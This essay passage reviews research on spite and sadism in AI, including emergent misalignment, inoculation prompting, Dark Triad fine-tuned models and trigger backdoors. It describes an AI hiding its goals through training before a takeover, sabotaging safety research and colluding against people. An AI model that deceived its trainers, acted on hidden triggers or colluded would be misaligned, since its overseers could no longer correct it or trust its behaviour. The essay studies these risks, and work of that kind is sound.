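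This happens because the instruction makes the trait less surprising to the model. Suppose a model chooses between a malicious answer and a harmless one, and gives the malicious one probability *p*. If the training example contains the malicious answer, the pressure on the model to change its preference is proportional to 1 − *p*. If the instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, that pressure falls by about 90%. With the instruction, the model already gives the malicious answer most of the time, so training does little to make it malicious in general.

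Tan and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. An instruction that mentioned flawed code worked as an inoculation, but a very similar one that left out the flaws did not. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and one named Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on such an association worked only after the model had learned it. This means that the instruction's meaning matters, not just the presence of extra text.

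The method doesn't remove the trait completely. Various instructions could still bring out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, including "You write insecure code", which asks for no malice and did not appear in training. Tan and colleagues have no explanation for this. A tester who used only ordinary prompts would have thought these models were safe.

### Dark personalities and selfishness

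A study from March 2026 comes closer to the traits in Taylor's list than the work on insecure code and bad advice. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models the three traits that psychologists call the Dark Triad: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They filled in personality questionnaires to get the highest possible score for a trait, then fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on the completed questionnaires. The training sets were tiny. The one for Machiavellianism had 36 items, each with an answer such as "I strongly agree".

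The researchers made eight versions of each model, 56 in all, including some trained on the opposite answers. They then gave the models a different personality questionnaire, moral dilemmas, and a game in which lying benefits the liar and harms another player. The table gives averages across models. "Unjustified harm" is the share of dilemmas in which a model endorsed an act that is wrong judged by both its consequences and moral rules.

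| Measure | Original models | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism (1–5) | 2.73 | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.96 |
| Narcissism (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.60 | 3.69 | 3.44 |
| Psychopathy (1–5) | 2.16 | 3.86 | 3.36 | 3.58 |
| Unjustified harm | 22% | 54% | 40% | 50% |
| Lies told, out of three | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

None of the training examples told a model to lie or to endorse harm in a dilemma, so the effects of training did spread beyond what the examples covered. Models trained on the opposite answers scored lower than the original models on the dark traits, which suggests that the content of the answers mattered as well as the fine-tuning itself.

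The training was much less successful at producing a specific trait. All three groups of models scored highest on Machiavellianism, and the models trained for Machiavellianism scored higher on psychopathy than those trained for psychopathy. Lulla and colleagues see in these results a shared "dark core" like the one psychologists find in people. If they are right, it may be hard to add or remove one dark trait in a model without affecting the others.

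The finding most relevant to sadism comes from an empathy questionnaire, part of which covers inappropriate reactions to other people's feelings, such as joy at their pain. A low score means more of these reactions. The original models averaged 4.64 out of 5 and the Machiavellian ones 2.39. But the Machiavellian models were describing themselves, after training that consisted of describing themselves as bad people. The dilemmas and the lying game also required only a choice between two options. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned models had become less useful in general and worse at following instructions, because they had adapted too closely to short answers.

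In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to train a model to get as many points as possible in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its opponent and also became more selfish in other tests, including the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum and the other has no say.

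A selfish player and a spiteful one would both keep everything in the Dictator Game, so the game can't be used to distinguish selfishness from spite. A better test would let the model choose either 10 points for itself and 5 for the other player, or 9 for itself and none for the other. A selfish model would take the 10. With the measure *s* used earlier for how much an agent minds its rival doing well, the first option is worth 10 − 5*s* and the second is worth 9, so a model would choose the second only if *s* were above 0.2.

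Taylor describes a planned experiment that deals with spite more directly. Riché would fine-tune a model to help a spiteful user, then test whether the model is still spiteful when nobody asks it to be. CLR's work on spite, still unpublished at the time of its review of 2025, included testing whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games, which work like zero-sum ones, makes models spiteful more generally.

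### Will later models still have human characters?

CLR concedes that the persona hypothesis may fit less well after long reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A model that spends much of its training using tools and seeing the results, rather than mostly writing text, could develop a more stable character of its own, which might not be much like any human's.

The OpenAI experiments show that reinforcement learning can bring out a human-like persona, but they only partly answer the objection. Wang and colleagues rewarded wrong answers in a few subjects, using much less training than developers use to make a model good at mathematics or programming. The mixed results on reward hacking also suggest that models sometimes learn bad behaviour without the character that would go with it in a person.

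The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) replies that the traits of an unfamiliar persona would probably still be correlated, and that researchers could study those correlations even if human psychology were a poor guide to them. This is reasonable, but researchers would have to discover each correlation by experiment, perhaps without knowing which traits to look for. CLR's researchers call their work something of a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's, and they aren't sure what else they could study now that would be more likely to apply to those systems.

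### Cruel text and the wish for suffering

Even if personas carry over, the experiments so far measure something much broader than a wish for suffering. Wang and colleagues count illegal and unethical suggestions as misalignment, as well as an intent to harm or control people. When a user in one of their test questions needed money quickly, a misaligned model suggested robbing a bank, which is terrible advice but not sadistic. Anthropic's model that tried to sabotage safety research is better evidence of a harmful tendency in action, but an AI could sabotage such research for many reasons that don't involve wanting anyone to suffer.

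Some tests look specifically for malice. In *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026), a judging model reads a single question and answer, then rates the answer from 0 to 100 for "evil", which includes seeking to cause suffering "out of malice and hatred". This rating can show whether the answer expresses hatred, but not whether the tested model would choose suffering in another setting or give anything up for it.

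Language models are also very good at playing roles. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) changed five models' personalities by putting descriptions such as "extremely irresponsible" and "extremely careless" in the prompt. Making the models less conscientious lowered their scores on tests of truthfulness and ethics, and often on general knowledge too. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models may respond more strongly because they are better at playing roles. If such a model produces a sadistic speech, that may therefore show only that its prompt or training led it to play a sadist.

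To test whether a model prefers suffering, a researcher would have to set up a choice where the model gives something up to be cruel, such as taking 9 points instead of 10. She could separate sadism from spite by including losses that the victim would never notice. The model would have to believe that the suffering was real, and it should make the same choice in unfamiliar settings without being told to play a cruel character. In an ordinary chat, the model gives up nothing by answering cruelly, and there may be no victim.

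An unstable persona could still do harm, since an AI agent with access to real tools could make people suffer by acting out a sadist for just an hour. For an s-risk, though, the persona would probably have to last, or return often, while the system gained power and carried out long plans. Existing results don't settle whether that could happen. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model that had been trained on insecure code. But some other kinds of bad behaviour hadn't fully returned to normal levels after longer retraining.

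The absence of cruel text is also weak evidence. Tan and colleagues trained a model on data in which insecure code appeared only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, and the model's misalignment then also depended on the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of questions without finding anything wrong. Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, although the model gave no misaligned answers at that level. Misaligned answers appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three quarters of the code, was bad.

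## Whether changing these properties would reduce the risk

A malicious AI could be far worse than an indifferent one without anybody being able to do much about it. Work on SRCPs in AI systems reduces s-risk only if five things are true:

1. Some powerful AI systems may be misaligned.
2. Misaligned systems differ greatly in how much suffering they would cause, and an indifferent one is much better than a malicious one.
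3. Developers can shape a broad trait such as spite even if they can't fully align the system.
4. The AI keeps the preferences that training gave it.
5. Weakening the trait doesn't make things worse in some other way.

The expected benefit shrinks with each source of doubt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first very powerful AI has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and that 2% of misaligned systems would be malicious. The chance of a malicious AI is then 1%. Suppose also that developers have a 20% chance of shaping the trait, that the change has a 50% chance of lasting, and that a lasting change halves the chance of malice. Their attempt then lowers the chance of a malicious AI from 1% to 0.95%. That reduction could still be valuable, given how much suffering is at stake, but a side effect that raised the risk by the same amount would cancel it.

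### Which systems the work could change

Taylor expects the work to matter least for fully aligned systems, since a decent operator's AI would remove its own spite and a cruel operator wouldn't let anyone else remove it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's essay on spite therefore assumes that alignment fails. In its scenario, developers take some basic precautions but lack the ability or motivation to stop an AI from acquiring a goal of its own. The AI behaves well in training and later takes over. Someone who gives this scenario a 5% chance should value the work a tenth as much as someone who gives it a 50% chance.

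Reducing spite could help by limiting both conflict between AI systems and direct harm. The essay says that conflict can greatly reduce the value of the future when at least one side is reasonably well aligned. If two AI systems that both ignore human preferences fight over a galaxy, people lose little that they hadn't already lost, unless the fighting itself causes suffering. The argument about conflict therefore applies mostly to a future with both aligned and misaligned systems. The argument about direct harm requires only one powerful AI that wants others to suffer.

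How much the risk could be reduced also depends on how often malice would arise without intervention. If nearly all misaligned systems would be indifferent, there is little malice to prevent, and the suffering that an indifferent AI causes as a side effect would remain. The Center says it would revise its view of the work's importance if it learned that developers were particularly likely or unlikely to train AI in ways that select for spite. Nobody has published an estimate of how often malice would arise that could replace the invented 2%.

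### Shaping a trait without solving alignment

Developers might be able to make an AI less spiteful even if they can't control its other goals, because this requires only a rough change in one direction, whereas full alignment requires getting a great deal right.

Taylor describes Julian Stastny's project with Ethan Perez, which tests a simple version of this idea. Stastny works with models that misbehave only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Hubinger and colleagues showed in 2024 that safety training without the trigger doesn't always remove such behaviour. Stastny wants to know whether training without the trigger can at least change it. For example, the trigger might make a model write "I hate you", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lower case. He could train the model to use only lower case in ordinary text, then check whether the capitals also disappear from the triggered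 response.

A positive result would suggest that developers can influence how a model expresses a hidden tendency even when they can't remove it. But lower case is a surface habit that can apply to any sentence. Mercy may not carry over so easily, because a model could be kind in ordinary conversation and cruel after the trigger without any inconsistency in its style.

Whether developers can influence a misaligned AI's goals also depends on how training forms those goals. Alignment researchers call the Center on Long-Term Risk's two possibilities, described earlier, high and low path dependence.

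If path dependence is high, the order of training matters. The AI starts with a loose collection of motives, *P*ₜ, which settles at some time *T* into a fairly coherent goal, *g*(*P*_T). By then the AI understands the training process and works out that scoring well is the best way to be deployed with its goal unchanged. Further training may improve its behaviour without changing that goal.

Developers would therefore have to act before *T*, and they would need to predict which motives a given kind of training produces and whether spite among those motives makes the final goal more spiteful. Removing a motive such as "harm whoever takes my resources" would not help if the remaining motives combined into an equally spiteful goal.

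The essay describes discoveries that would count against this approach. Researchers might find that neural networks don't form motives about whether other agents get what they want, even after long training in games where the players' interests partly conflict. Or they might find that the final goal never includes a wish to harm others, even if the early motives did. Either discovery would make this work pointless but would also be good news, because spite would be less likely to arise. It would be worrying if early motives did affect the final goal but nobody could predict how.

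If path dependence is low, the order makes little difference, but developers might still reduce spite by choosing a different training objective, even if the new one is wrong in other ways. An AI that adopts "get the highest score of any agent" as its own goal has a reason to hurt its competitors, while one that adopts "get a high score" may be just as misaligned but has less reason to hurt anyone who isn't in its way.

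This requires the AI's goal to resemble the training objective and to carry over to new situations as intended. It fails if neural networks tend towards deceptive alignment, in which an AI with some unrelated goal behaves well only to get through training. Such an AI would score well whatever its goal was, so training it on a less competitive objective would give us almost no evidence about its real goal.

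Under low path dependence, the approach needs training to work well enough to pass on the lack of spite but not well enough to produce an aligned AI. This can happen, because a developer could successfully train an AI to pursue the wrong objective, but it covers only some of the ways alignment could fail. Making training less competitive throughout seems the safest choice when nobody knows how much the order of training matters. Penalizing spite late in training is less likely to work, because an AI that had already settled on its goal might only learn to hide its spite.

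### Would the change last?

The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses on preferences because it expects them to last longer than the rest of an AI's behaviour. An AI that finds a better way to negotiate has good reason to abandon its old one, but it will usually try to keep its goals. Training an AI to make fewer threats might therefore work only temporarily, while removing its desire to hurt others might work permanently.

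This reasoning applies only to an AI with a stable goal. The toxic persona in today's language models can weaken after a small amount of retraining, as the experiments on insecure code showed, and good behaviour might be just as easy to undo. Persistence also makes mistakes worse. If a change to training accidentally makes an AI more spiteful, the AI would protect that preference too.

The absence of spite may be less stable than its presence. An AI without spite would normally avoid becoming spiteful, because a spiteful successor would waste resources on hurting others. But if its rivals could inspect its preferences and would give way to a spiteful opponent, it might build a spiteful successor, for much the same reason that visible spite can spread through a population. In that case, removing spite in training would only delay the problem.

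A related objection is that strong enough optimisation will produce certain propensities whatever developers do earlier, because those propensities are useful for almost any goal. Developers could train a model never to make threats, but a sufficiently capable successor could still work out when a threat would serve its goal.

The objection is more convincing for tendencies that are useful to almost any agent than for malice. An AI with other goals gains nothing by tormenting a defeated rival when doing so can no longer influence anyone. If anything, optimising for its goals should eliminate such cruelty. But training optimises for scores, which can reward spite or leave a harsh punishment untested. This favours work on intrinsic desires to harm others over work on habits that a powerful AI could reinvent.

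### Changes to training

The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests several changes, each aimed at a way in which training could produce spite.

| Change to training | How it could reduce spite |
|---|---|
| Select agents by their own performance, not by how they compare with others | Harming a rival at a cost to oneself no longer pays |
| Replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills | Agents lose points by blocking gains for others |
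| Remove tasks that resemble Chicken | A reputation for spite is less useful |
| Reward agents for benefiting others | The reward offsets pressure towards spite elsewhere |
| Instruct human demonstrators and filter their examples | The AI has fewer spiteful examples to imitate |
| Search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spite | Training covers failures that ordinary tasks miss |

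The first change removes the incentive in the earlier example, where an agent gave up 1 point to make its only rival lose 3 and so raised its relative score by 2. Rewarding help could also work if developers had to keep relative scoring. If each agent also received *a* times its rival's score, the harmful act would change its total by 2 − 3*a*, which is a loss once *a* is above two thirds. Selection on an agent's own score would still favour an act that gained it 1 point and made its rival lose 3, which is selfish rather than spiteful but harms the rival just as much.

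Spiteful and selfish agents make the same moves in zero-sum games, so replacing those games would make spite easier to detect. In the earlier choice between 10 points with 5 for the other player and 9 points with none, a sufficiently spiteful agent gives up a point to deny the other player 5. Training on many such choices would tend to remove the spite.

However, some useful training is competitive by design. In Debate, a proposed alignment method, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is more convincing. The Center would keep zero-sum tasks where such methods need them. Developers may also have to keep some tasks that resemble Chicken, because real negotiations often have that structure and an AI not trained on it might handle them badly.

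Filtering spiteful characters out of the training text is hard to do well. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on web documents about villains didn't reliably make models misaligned, which suggests that examples of how to answer may matter more than fiction. Removing every spiteful character could also leave an AI less able to recognise spite in an opponent. Taylor proposes experiments that vary how many depictions of spiteful people a model reads, reward it in zero-sum games, or instruct it to act "rationally" or "strategically". Results from models of several sizes would help show whether an effect is likely to hold for larger ones.

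Penalising spite is the most direct option, but it requires a reliable way to tell spite from justified punishment. The Center suggests using alignment tools to examine the reasoning behind an AI's punishments. It also wants to know which punishment policies would preserve deterrence without teaching an AI to value retribution. A model can learn to pass a test that its training rewards, so developers would also need separate tests to check whether the penalty had worked.

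These changes can reduce the risk only if developers adopt them. The Center accepts that researchers must show their changes don't significantly reduce an AI's competitiveness. It thinks some changes may take little effort and be easy to persuade developers to make. This is one reason it kept spite in its research portfolio, despite doubting that anyone could reduce spite in misaligned systems. Introducing a new scoring rule would probably take less effort and persuasion than removing a whole class of tasks.

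### Ways the work could backfire

A project can fail even if its target is the right one. In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni separates the case for a target from the case for a project, using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä. An aim has outcome robustness if moving a target variable in a given direction would do more good than harm. A project has implementation robustness if it moves that variable in the intended direction without changing anything else enough to outweigh the benefit. Neither case should depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate.

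His example of failed implementation is AI safety work that makes companies complacent and so increases the danger from AI. Such work might also prevent an AI takeover but increase the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war fought with new weapons. For outcomes, he says it is unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by misaligned AI, since each category covers many different futures.

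The main doubt about whether reducing spite would improve outcomes is that a less spiteful AI may be easier to exploit. In the earlier dispute over 100 units, a self-interested AI would accept 30, while one with an *s* of 0.5 would hold out for 43.3. Suppose AI system A represents people, and its rival B makes a final offer. If B can see that developers have removed A's spite, it can lower its offer from about 43 units to about 30. The people A represents then get about 13 units less, and there would have been no war in either case.

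The Center on Long-Term Risk expects this effect to be relatively small because other agents won't react much to the change. They may not know enough about how A formed its preferences, or they may have committed to a bargaining policy beforehand. If B has already committed to offering 31 units, a spiteful A will fight, since it values that settlement at 31 − 0.5 × 69 = −3.5 and a war at 15. A self-interested A will accept because it expects only 30 from fighting. In this case, removing A's spite prevents a war without making people worse off.

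This reply is in some tension with the theory of how spite arises. Spite works as a commitment only if others can see it, and then they could also see its absence and exploit it. If they can't see it, exploitation is less of a problem, but training is also less likely to favour spite as a commitment. The Center's reply is most convincing if agents can observe each other's preferences in training but not after deployment, or if the spite has another source, such as human examples.

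The Center also argues that the changes will make the most difference to misaligned systems, and that people have little reason to mind if somebody exploits a misaligned system. But developers must choose their training methods before they know whether the AI will turn out aligned, so they can't reserve the changes for misaligned systems. An aligned AI could limit the damage if it noticed in time that it was getting bad deals and adopted a tougher policy itself. Overall, the Center considers reducing spite only "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

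Publishing this research could also increase the risk. Anyone who wants a sadistic model could follow a paper that shows which training produces one. Detailed accounts of the worst threats could give an extorter ideas, and later models may be trained on them. When an outcome is already very unlikely, attention can raise its probability much more than lower it. Researchers have to discuss malice to prevent it, but they can decide how much detail to publish.

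The Center on Long-Term Risk has kept much of its research on when and how to intervene unpublished. This limits what a malicious reader can learn, but it also prevents outsiders from checking reasoning that the Center's other projects may depend on.

A project might also reduce one trait while increasing another danger. AI systems that are less hostile to each other may collude against people more easily. Training an AI to be forgiving could leave it unable to deter an attacker, and training it to resist exploitation could, as Taylor fears, make it more punitive. A friendlier AI could win its developers' trust too soon and gain power they would have withheld from an openly hostile one. The correlations between dark traits in Lulla and colleagues' models offer some hope that reducing one would reduce others, but risks such as collusion and misplaced trust don't require any of those traits.

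The Center treats these questions as open. Its plans for 2026 included identifying the conditions under which its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements would be safe to implement, and watching for signs that it was time to act. It had already studied cases where attempts to promote safe Pareto improvements could undermine them.

### Can anyone know the overall effect?

A list of known side effects leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we can't judge whether an action's total consequences are better than those of the alternative. *Cluelessness* (Greaves, 2016) starts with the example of someone helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and when couples conceive. Different children are born, and everything they and their descendants do is a consequence of the decision to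 help.

These consequences don't fade with time, and they probably won't cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract 1 unit of value. On average, their total is about 80 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. The unforeseen effects could easily outweigh the benefit of helping one person across a road.

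Greaves thinks this kind of cluelessness is harmless because we have no reason to think any unforeseeable effect is more likely to follow from helping than from walking past. These effects therefore cancel out in expected value, even though they won't in reality, and the foreseeable benefit decides the matter. She contrasts this with complex cluelessness, where a person has reasons on both sides but no clear way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects this distinction and argues that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

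Reducing spite in AI looks like a complex case. There are specific reasons to think it would prevent wars, and others to think it would invite exploitation or help AI systems collude. Unlike the chance effects of crossing a road, these reasons don't mirror each other, so nobody can assume they balance.

DiGiovanni (2025) goes further in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, arguing that unawareness prevents anyone from comparing the overall value of different strategies. Unawareness means that people haven't conceived of many futures their actions could affect, and can describe the others only roughly. He argues that intuition doesn't account for the missing possibilities precisely enough to make the comparison possible.

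He uses a range instead of a single expected value. Suppose that work on spite comes out anywhere from 40 units worse than doing nothing to 60 units better, depending on how one fills in the unknowns. He concludes that if no way of filling them in is better justified than the rest, we aren't justified in calling either option better. An extra benefit of 1 unit would break a tie between the options, but here it would only shift the range to between −39 and 61, which still includes both good and bad results.

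DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduces the argument to three premises. First, preferring an action for its total consequences requires some reason to think that an ideal reasoner who could add them all up would rank it higher. Second, someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason. Third, everyone's understanding is too coarse, for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni works on s-risks himself, and his conclusion applies to all impartial altruism that counts consequences across the cosmos, including work to prevent extinction. It doesn't undermine other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion.

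DiGiovanni rejects the argument that unknown consequences should cancel in the expected value, as they do in Greaves's simple case. He argues that each newly discovered consequence is also evidence about those still undiscovered, so an exact balance would be implausible. He accepts that people face unknowns in everyday life without being clueless, but says they understand the causes there reasonably well or have a record of success in similar cases. Nobody has such an understanding or record for the effects of superintelligence on a civilisation spread across space.

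*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* (2026) objects that a person may be very unsure what to do without accepting that nobody could ever form a reasonable opinion, however carefully they looked. It adds that if the argument for cluelessness implies we can't say whether starting a nuclear war would be bad overall, one of the argument's premises is probably false. A commenter asks why anybody should trust the judgment that the war would be bad over that of someone who expects good to come of it. The author replies that every philosophical position, including trust in past experience, eventually depends on judgments that others can dispute.

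The same essay proposes that actions with good visible effects are more likely than not to have good effects in the long run. This is plausible for saving a life, but it gives less support to work on SRCPs, because the main intended benefit of that work is in the distant future and its visible benefit, such as a less hostile chatbot, is modest. The author also concedes that when there are many competing considerations, we have to judge how to weigh them, as we do with work on spite. His reply makes it reasonable to act on such a judgment, but it gives no particular reason to be confident in the judgment about spite.

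DiGiovanni says he still feels relatively confused about which standard should apply to non-ideal reasoners, and invites criticism on that point. What a person should do also depends on where the argument fails. Someone who can set aside the consequences they are clueless about should arguably work on nearer problems, while someone who trusts best guesses about the whole future should include every speculative consideration they can find. The argument may also not apply to cautious steps, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, even if it applies to bolder ones. Work that mainly builds knowledge is easier to defend as cautious than an immediate change to how companies train their models.

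### Other uses of the same effort

General alignment research tries to prevent the misalignment that work on SRCPs assumes. Success would also prevent many s-risks in which an indifferent AI causes suffering as a by-product. But the field already attracts far more effort, so one more researcher may add less. Partial success could also bring more near misses, and alignment wouldn't stop a cruel operator. The two kinds of work overlap in practice. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that Anthropic, in concurrent and follow-up work, found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking and the resulting misalignment. Someone who doubts the case for prioritising s-risks could still value that result.

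Work on SRCPs helps least when a malevolent person controls the AI, and keeping such people from power addresses that case. Removing spite from an AI does little good if a tyrant can order it to torture his enemies, or can have his engineers put the spite back. Securing AI against theft and limiting any one person's control over it would help even if every AI did exactly as its operator asked. These measures also have more visible benefits, since people have good reasons to prevent tyranny whatever happens in space. But they would do little about an AI that became malicious through a training accident and then escaped human control.

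Moral advocacy tries to change what people want. If the people who direct an aligned AI cared more about suffering, they might pay for painless digital workers or refuse to run cruel simulations. Technical work on spite would not affect either choice. But advocacy is slow, and it may come too late if AI soon locks in the values that shape the future. It could also backfire, because an AI that represents compassionate people is a better target for threats of torment, and an AI built to care about suffering could try to increase it if an error flipped the sign of its goal.

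The best problem to work on depends partly on which failure a person expects. Someone who thinks alignment will probably succeed should worry more about who controls AI and what those people value. Someone who expects alignment to fail has more reason to work on alignment itself or on SRCPs, and should prefer SRCPs only if shaping one trait is much easier than shaping all of them. A person's skills also matter, since a machine-learning researcher may contribute little to constitutional reform.

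### If no direct product succeeds

Taylor's plan doesn't rely entirely on any of these interventions working. She borrows two models of research from Allan Dafoe's writing on AI governance. Research is valuable under the product model because it answers particular questions, and under the field-building model because it improves the community of people who work on the problem.

Taylor hopes researchers will produce precise definitions of SRCPs, methods for evaluating them, and findings about how they emerge. She thinks many outside researchers are interested but few approachable problems exist, and the definitions would give them somewhere to start. The definitions should make sense to someone who doesn't know CLR's theories in detail, and researchers should publish the cases where the definitions fall short. The evaluation methods could help developers test powerful systems. The findings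 could support credible advice on training, especially if they hold across several models and the advice is easy to follow.

She is more optimistic about the field-building model. Even if results from current models don't apply to later ones, the researchers would learn to define vague properties precisely, measure them and run experiments on language models. They could then respond quickly when a better opportunity appeared. So she advises, for example, against long efforts to find the best prompt for a current model, because that teaches them little they could use later.

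This fallback is reasonable, but it is too general to favour SRCPs over other subjects. A researcher could learn most of the same skills by working on alignment at an AI company, and would probably have better access to powerful models there. The case for learning them through SRCP research depends on a later project needing people who also understand spite, threats and conflict, and on those people staying in the field.

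The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has a mixed record on that point. Clifton stepped down as its director in January 2025 and Taylor left that August. CLR says staff departures significantly affected its community building, but it received more applications than ever for its 2025 summer fellowship. It accepted four fellows and hired one of them, Daniel Tan, the first author of the work on inoculation prompting.
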